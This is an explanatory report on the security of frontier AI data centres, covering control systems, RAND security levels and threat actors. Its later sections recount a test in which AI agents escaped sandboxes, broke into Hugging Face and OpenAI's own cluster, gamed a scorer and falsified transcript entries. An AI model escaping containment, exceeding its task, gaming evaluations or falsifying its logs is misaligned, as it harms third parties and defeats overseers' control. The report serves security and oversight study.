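# Security of the computing, training and control systems behind frontier AI

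## What are the computing, training and control systems behind a frontier model?

The security of frontier AI infrastructure concerns the machines and software that companies use to build, run and supervise frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models in large data centres on thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that perform the large volume of arithmetic AI requires. Training produces the model weights, a set of numbers that can fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model.

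A model's development infrastructure consists of the chips, networks, storage, code, data and tools that its developer uses to build and test it. A much smaller group of systems, the control systems, manages the rest by starting and stopping jobs, granting access, releasing models and monitoring for problems.

### From raw data to a user's request

To train a model, a developer first scrapes text, images, video and documents from public sources or buys them. The data enters the data centre through a data transfer node, a gateway server for moving large volumes in and out. It is then kept in object storage, which holds each item as a unit with its own identifier and offers two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats object storage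 as the backbone of an AI data centre's storage. Preprocessing programs then cut the data into tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. Anyone with permission to write to the storage at this stage can change what the model will learn.

To start training, a researcher submits a job to a scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. The usual choices are Slurm, long common in scientific computing, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing. The scheduler reserves a block of servers and starts the training program on all of them. In the openly documented runs behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source language models, each server had eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and about 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory. The largest models do not fit on one such server during training, so the program spreads the weights over many. The servers constantly exchange gradients,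 the calculated corrections to the weights, over a very fast internal network.

Large runs last weeks or months, and in clusters of this size hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the weights and training state from which a run can resume. The K2-Horizon engineers saved one about every 250 training steps. The machines wrote each checkpoint in pieces, and a scheduled job then copied the finished checkpoint to Amazon's S3 storage service so it would survive a failure of the cluster's own file system. Each copy must also be protected. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to stolen weights.

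Software issues many of the commands during a training run. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the management layer removes a faulty machine from the pool, assigns a replacement and restarts the job from its last checkpoint. The K2-Horizon engineers also ran a monitor on the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. The monitor flagged a run for restart when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and rose above 1.2 at least once. The engineers used the word "intervention" only for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code.

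*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes in more detail how the Chinese company controls its training jobs. A central controller schedules jobs and handles failures through agents, small programs that run beside each job and manage its training processes. Each agent reports to the controller at regular intervals and accepts software updates while the job is running. Spare machines on standby poll the controller until it activates them.

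After the main training run, developers usually refine the model with reinforcement learning. One set of machines generates attempts at tasks (rollouts), and another set, the trainers, adjusts the weights based on the attempts' scores. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system with a control plane, which diagnoses faults and assigns machines, and a separate data plane, where the GPUs work. If a trainer fails, all the trainers restart, but if a rollout machine fails, the controller restarts or replaces only that machine.

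By now copies of the weights exist in several places. RAND counted five environments in which a developer has to protect them:

- training
- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning
- the company's own internal use
- the public service
- installations that another organisation runs on its own premises

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical gate that requires final human approval before a model moves from testing into public service. The approver would confirm that the permissions, version and sign-offs are in order. Without such a gate, a developer can put the wrong model into service by accident.

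A user's request arrives at an AI gateway, which applies usage limits, filters sensitive content and passes the request to a server that has the weights loaded. That server produces the answer token by token, and the operator often logs both the request and the reply for security and auditing. Customers expect the model to be available online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply store the weights offline and has to keep them on machines that serve traffic from the internet.

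Few published accounts explain who may issue commands on a frontier developer's systems. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which describes research clusters run with Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a Microsoft identity service verified each person's identity, and Kubernetes roles limited what that person could do. A key management service stored the credentials. Researchers obtained time-limited permissions through an in-house tool, AccessManager, and several people had to approve changes to the infrastructure itself. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting access conflicts with researchers' need for enough access to the machines to do their work.

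### The four zones of an AI data centre

NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) sorts these systems into four zones, using a scheme NIST had drawn up earlier for scientific supercomputers.

- The **computing zone** holds the accelerator servers and their fast networks. Preprocessing, training and the answering of requests happen here.
- The **data storage zone** holds the raw data, the processed datasets and the checkpoints, in layers that run from fast local disks to cheap bulk storage.
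- The **access zone** connects the data centre to the outside. It checks the identity of users and administrators, and it normally houses the AI gateway and the data transfer nodes.
- The **management zone** is where administrators configure everything else. Job schedulers, identity management, auditing and system monitoring run here, as do most of the functions of the security operations centre, the team that looks for intrusions.

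The scheme covers only the computing environment. NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controllers, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort.

An AI data centre is much like a scientific supercomputer. Some of the differences matter little for security, such as AI accelerators calculating with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers where scientific simulations use 32 or 64 bits. Differences in the access zone matter more, because they expose an AI data centre to more attackers. A supercomputer serves a known community of scientists, while an AI data centre may take requests from the public, pull in outside data and share models with other parties. Its operators also have to watch for threats that physics simulations don't face, such as prompts that hijack a model or mass queries meant to clone it.

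Scale adds to the difficulty. New AI data centres can be far larger than the machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that their complexity and speed make logging and detecting anomalies much harder. Machines fail every day for innocent reasons, so an attacker's interference is easier to miss. Some training runs no longer fit in one building. Microsoft links data centres at different locations with dedicated fibre to train a model together, and the links between sites become targets too.

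### What counts as a control system

Control systems manage the other systems. They handle job scheduling, server management, identities and keys, model release, monitoring and shutdown, and power and cooling. Most are in NIST's management zone. NIST's draft doesn't cover the power and cooling controllers, but they count as control systems here because an attacker could stop the computing by turning off the cooling.

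These systems need closer guarding than ordinary servers because an attacker who controls them can affect a whole training run. If an attacker takes over one server during a large run, that server may hold only a fragment of the weights, and the scheduler will probably drop it if it misbehaves. Taking over the scheduler would let the attacker run any program on every machine in the job, choose the checkpoint from which the run resumes, or cancel the run. In an arrangement like ByteDance's, the controller already has an agent beside every job, which would give the attacker a route to those machines.

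Server management systems can give an intruder similar reach. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its boot settings and update its firmware. These controllers have known weaknesses, and because they run independently of the operating system, security software on the server may not detect an attack through them. An administrator's account on the identity system is at least as useful to an intruder, who can use it to create logins that look legitimate. Auditing and monitoring also run in the management zone, so an intruder there may be able to turn off alerts.

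Ordinary servers still pose risks. One that answers users' requests may have access to a complete set of weights, and Guo and Tomlinson note that a single failed node can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. The damage from one stolen account also depends on how the developer has divided authority. Where infrastructure changes need several approvals and permissions expire, as OpenAI described, a stolen password lets an attacker do much less. Some accounts belong to autonomous AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson class as insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because they too act from inside the system.

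### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters anything without permission, and availability means that the system keeps working.

The theft of a model's weights is the clearest example of a loss of confidentiality. The owner still has the model, but the thief now has a copy that no one can recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors could remove the safeguards from a stolen model without facing the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer.

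An altered checkpoint is a loss of integrity. If someone changes the saved weights and the run later restarts from that file, training continues from the altered weights. Where restarts are automatic, nobody has to approve this. Integrity can also fail without an attacker. Some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and then return wrong results with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption.

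A halted training run is a loss of availability. Thousands of accelerators sit idle while the operators find the cause, which might be a broken node, a cancelled job or a cooling fault.

These aims can conflict. Copying checkpoints to a second site protects availability but gives thieves a second target. RAND puts secrecy first at its highest level of protection, where staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to repair a critical fault in a live service.

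### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, whose figures are rough upper bounds.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
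|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, in routine operations | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | SL4 |
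| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Besides larger budgets, attackers at OC4 and OC5 can draw on a state's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications, and those at OC5 also have infrastructure and access built up over decades. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Insiders don't fit the table well, because a disgruntled researcher already has a login but lacks a team and a million-dollar budget. RAND placed insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

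Each security level describes a system that can withstand the attacker in its row. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, while at SL5 this need only be plausible. To fill in the levels, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and, with the help of 32 experts, scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each attacker capacity. They placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack the defence was meant to stop, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

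The scale is now commonly used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the scale's top level, and developers cite the levels in their safety policies. One developer promised protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes that phrase as vague and points out that RAND defined its attackers in numbers but never gave a probability for "likely".

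The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement, since nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

RAND also designed the scale only for the theft of weights, not for threats to integrity or availability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the unpublished knowledge of how to build better models more cheaply. A company may reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Both scales concern secrecy. Many of the measures would also hinder a saboteur, but a high rating does not guarantee that nobody can alter a checkpoint or halt a training run.

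## Who would attack these systems, and what would they gain?

RAND's scale ranks attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation. Their aims also matter, because they determine which systems need the most protection. Thieves want the model weights or the research behind them, extortionists may only need to stop a training run, and some attackers want only the accelerators.

### What each attacker stands to gain

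Criminal groups want money. They can demand a ransom for stolen weights or sell them to someone who could not build the model. They can also lock an operator out of its cluster, and the operator has reason to pay quickly because thousands of idle accelerators are costly. A group with undetected access may instead use the accelerators itself, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals gain little from secretly corrupting a model unless a client is paying them to do it. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations at the same capacity level as criminal groups, OC3, but they would want a stolen model for the harm it could help them do.

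Rival companies would probably gain more from stealing technical knowledge than from stealing a model. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk exposure every time a customer used it, but it could use a stolen training method in its own models with little outward sign. Sabotaging or halting a competitor's training run might gain a rival some weeks. For an established company, that is a small benefit given the risk of prosecution, though the risk is lower if its government protects it.

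Insiders start with access that an outsider might need months to obtain. An employee may take research to a new employer, sell a password, run private jobs on the company's accelerators or damage a training run out of resentment. Others act for someone else. RAND's list of attacks includes bribing or extorting employees and sending a recruit to apply for a job at the company. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one.

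States have the widest range of reasons to attack. Theft gives a state's companies and armed forces a model they did not have to develop, and shows them what a rival's model can do. Sabotage could slow another country's AI programme or plant a weakness in models its government relies on. Disruption would be most useful in a crisis. Computing power matters most to states that can't obtain as much as they need. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

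States also have the means. RAND cited a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a 2015 estimate that North Korea spends 10 to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations. States stockpile zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) reports that since 2016 China has turned East Asia's zero-day market into a supplier for its military and intelligence services, while the United States buys zero-days in a more fragmented and cautious way. A developer's own government can also be a threat. RAND warned that its estimates understate the danger in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic companies.

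AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, are a newer kind of insider. An agent may break rules to finish a task or score well on a test, rather than to sell the weights. It might, for example, take extra accelerators, an answer key or an administrator's password. A model with goals its developer did not intend might go further and copy its own weights elsewhere or interfere with its successor's training.

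An agent can also leak secrets without any such goal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with access to a company's whole codebase may show employees material from projects they aren't allowed to see. They also warn that an outsider could poison training data so that the finished model collects secrets or sends them out when triggered.

### Why model weights concentrate value

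A developer spends heavily on accelerators, data and research to produce one set of files, and copying those files costs almost nothing by comparison. In 2024 RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough accelerators to run it. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Anyone reproducing the weights without stealing them would need the data, methods and computing power to train the model.

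The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Filters, account checks and monitoring for misuse run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the stolen weights. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals are in the weights, but further training can remove them. A stolen copy may therefore be worth more than a paid account to a buyer who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

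Architecture and training data are valuable too, but RAND considered them harder to protect than weights. An engineer can remember an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights are too large to memorise, and few people need to read them in full, so a developer has a better chance of guarding them.

### Why algorithmic insights may be worth as much

Newer models will overtake a stolen one, but stolen knowledge of how to build models can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole this method before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but could have made each later language model they trained much more usable.

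Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same accelerators. In language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, estimates about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a range of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI tracked the smallest amount of training that had matched each level of capability, and included improvements made after the main training run. Even at threefold, a thief who obtained a full year's worth of insights could train as though its cluster were three times as large.

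Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He can see training figures that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than public estimates had typically assumed. If that is right, more organisations have the computing power to benefit from a stolen method than those estimates would suggest.

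Computing power still limits what a thief can do, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A thief without accelerators, data and skilled engineers can make little direct use of a training recipe, but could sell it to someone who has them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Some insights also give an advantage for only a few weeks before another company finds the same thing.

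Insights are harder to guard than weights because people have to share them to use them. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to explain at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways of stealing them. Most come from RAND's earlier list for weights, but six are new:

- coaxing insights out of staff in conversation
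- learning them from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model collects insights

The 20 experts consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes of attack, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees.

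Each of the five insight security levels adds measures to those already required for weights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, a programme for detecting insider threats and a divided network. At the fourth and fifth, researchers may have to work in shielded, isolated rooms, pass government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. A company could put its weights behind a narrow interface without changing most people's work, but restricting ideas this tightly would change how the whole company does research.

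### Which attacks are feasible for whom

RAND's 2024 report sorts 38 ways of stealing weights ("attack vectors") into nine categories. The table gives one example from each category, with RAND's score for each level of attacker capacity. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
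|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Exploiting flaws in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
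| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

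Amateurs score as high as 3 on only three of the 38 vectors, which are tricking staff, using exposed credentials and attacking unpatched software. Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) score 4 or 5 on 13 vectors, and a top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20. Some attacks, such as an armed break-in or planting a job candidate, are realistic only for states, and every attacker below OC4 scores 1 on them.

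The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1, so a well-defended developer should do better. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. But each score is for a single operation. Leading states can mount many in a year, and an attack that usually fails will probably succeed if enough attackers try it.

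These numbers are all expert judgements, not measured rates of success. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND's researchers chose scores that reflected the centre of opinion instead of calculating averages. The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and least about spying, physical break-ins, supply chains and what states can do. Those areas of least agreement are where a developer most needs reliable figures. RAND thought the scores might be too low, because the public never learns of most advanced operations and many go undetected for years.

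### How AI lowers the cost of an attack

RAND collected its scores before AI models could do much skilled hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and at turning them into working attacks.

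The research group Epoch AI checked that description against the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploitation, so the results support the half of Anthropic's claim that concerns exploitation.

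The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it judged better which flaws were real and serious, which saves human experts time.

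A theft takes many steps, so the ability to connect them matters as much as skill at any single one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of these simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a model that completes the attack would not necessarily get through a frontier developer's defences.

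AI also lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner after it is disclosed. Firefox's developers publish the code of some security fixes before the update reaches users, so anyone can study the code to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave such fixes to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 per attack. Each attack required one click from the victim. Even users who installed every update promptly would have been exposed until the update was released.

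In 2024, RAND's weakest category of attacker was an amateur with a total budget of $1,000, whom it scored at 2 for attacks on flaws that were known but not fully patched. It also gave $500,000 as an example estimate for a way to run code remotely in the Chrome browser. The Chrome and Firefox prices are not directly comparable, because the model could use the Firefox fixes to work out where to look. Still, RAND's scores for amateurs and lone professionals are probably too low now, at least for attacks that depend on writing software. AI helps much less with bribing an engineer or entering a building.

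Defenders can use the same models, as Project Glasswing's participants did, but a fix protects nobody until operators install it. In October 2026 the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered his view of the risks of open models after a wave of critical disclosures, but he still saw the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Faster attacks make every delay more dangerous for an AI data centre, where installing an update may mean interrupting a training run that lasts for weeks.

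### Would a thief gain much over an open model?

Free open-weight models may reduce the incentive to steal a closed model, but they trail closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, and AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

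The delay is short enough to support the objection. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A criminal who had stolen Mythos 5 in June would have had roughly five months' advantage over one who waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

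A competitor could also use distillation, which means sending a model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This doesn't require a break-in, because it works through the same public service that paying customers use. RAND nevertheless scored distillation low, at 2 for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations and 3 for the most capable states. It marked the score as one that could change very rapidly, and most of the experts agreed that they were highly uncertain about AI-specific attacks in general.

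Distillation is only a partial substitute for theft. The copier needs accelerators and engineers to train the new model. That model learns only from the answers it receives, so it may miss abilities that the questions didn't elicit. The developer can also limit or cut off an account that sends suspiciously many questions. Stolen weights give the thief the model's full capability at once, and nobody can cut off access to the copy.

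A competitor also cannot distil a model that it cannot query. Leading developers keep models for internal use that are stronger than anything they sell, and Raschka's comparison leaves them out. OpenAI included one in the figures it published in November 2026 on how well its models predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If capabilities are rising at anything like that pace, a three-month lead is worth more than it used to be. Developers of open-weight models may also have unreleased models, so the true gap between the laboratories is unknown. A thief inside a leading developer's network could still steal a model that is not available to download.

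A gap of a few months between models can also decide whether an attack works at all. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never gained full control (the ability to run any code it chose), while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see what those models could do. Customers don't get that version, but someone who stole a model could produce something close to it.

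The value of a stolen model depends on who steals it. Most criminals can do nearly as well by downloading an open model and waiting for the next one. A state preparing a cyber operation, or a company racing a rival, may highly value a lead of a few months. Both would also want the insights behind the model, which publishing its weights does not fully disclose. Open models make even less difference to an attacker who wants to corrupt a checkpoint, halt a training run or use the accelerators, because these attacks target the developer's own machines.

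## What attacks and accidents have already happened?

The best documented break-in at an AI company was at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hundreds of AI agents attacked it during a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both as agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

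### The break-in at Hugging Face

Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards against hacking that its public models have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still reach one shared server, running Artifactory, from which they installed software packages. They exchanged messages through this server, then exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in it to get onto the internet. There they found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to upload datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and, later, run the agents' commands.

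The dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August show how many warnings came before anyone understood what was happening.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory during training | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
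| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruder and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
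| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and made an announcement |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took credentials, some private test data and four private code repositories. They went from their first server to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into use.

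Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. The company also checked its published software and found it clean. Other developers build on what they download from the site, so a hidden change could have spread to their systems.

Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing who the attacker was. Its engineers first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

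OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. The agents' files contained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response, and the name of OpenAI's server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

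### Why the agents did it

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

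Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, in which the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They searched for a way to fool it, and some attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other test runs that would reveal how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this transcript check.

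The two reports differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents inferred Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR found that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers. If METR is right, securing the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

The agents also achieved more as a group than they would have alone. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

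About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which the log showed one command while the machine ran another. The ones METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to spot.

METR's account has other limits. OpenAI set the period under study, which ended on 13 July. It could also redact confidential material, though METR said that OpenAI redacted nothing important without an explanation. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the text because there was so much of it. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

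### The access to OpenAI's research computers

The events of 19 July came after the period METR studied, so the public account comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. In one test run, agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to take over the machine running their sandbox. In another, agents running a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the Artifactory server. They used the keys to make themselves administrators again, two weeks after OpenAI first removed an intruder from that service.

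From there, agents gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster. They also obtained access tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage identities in its cloud. An outside attacker with the same access to these control systems could have done great damage. The agents also opened public connections that may have exposed part of the internal research network to the internet.

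OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products, but the clean-up disrupted its research. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down 311 software repositories that had carried the agents' messages, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it.

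California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to declare these practices a public nuisance, order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

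The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's timeline partly supports this claim. Its staff had seen agents break out onto the internet in May and take over the package server in June, and the tests resumed two days after staff shut that server down. The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its defence, it had blocked the routes it knew of, and the agents escaped in July through a separate flaw that nobody had reported. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

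### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian summary of Washington Post reporting, the agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

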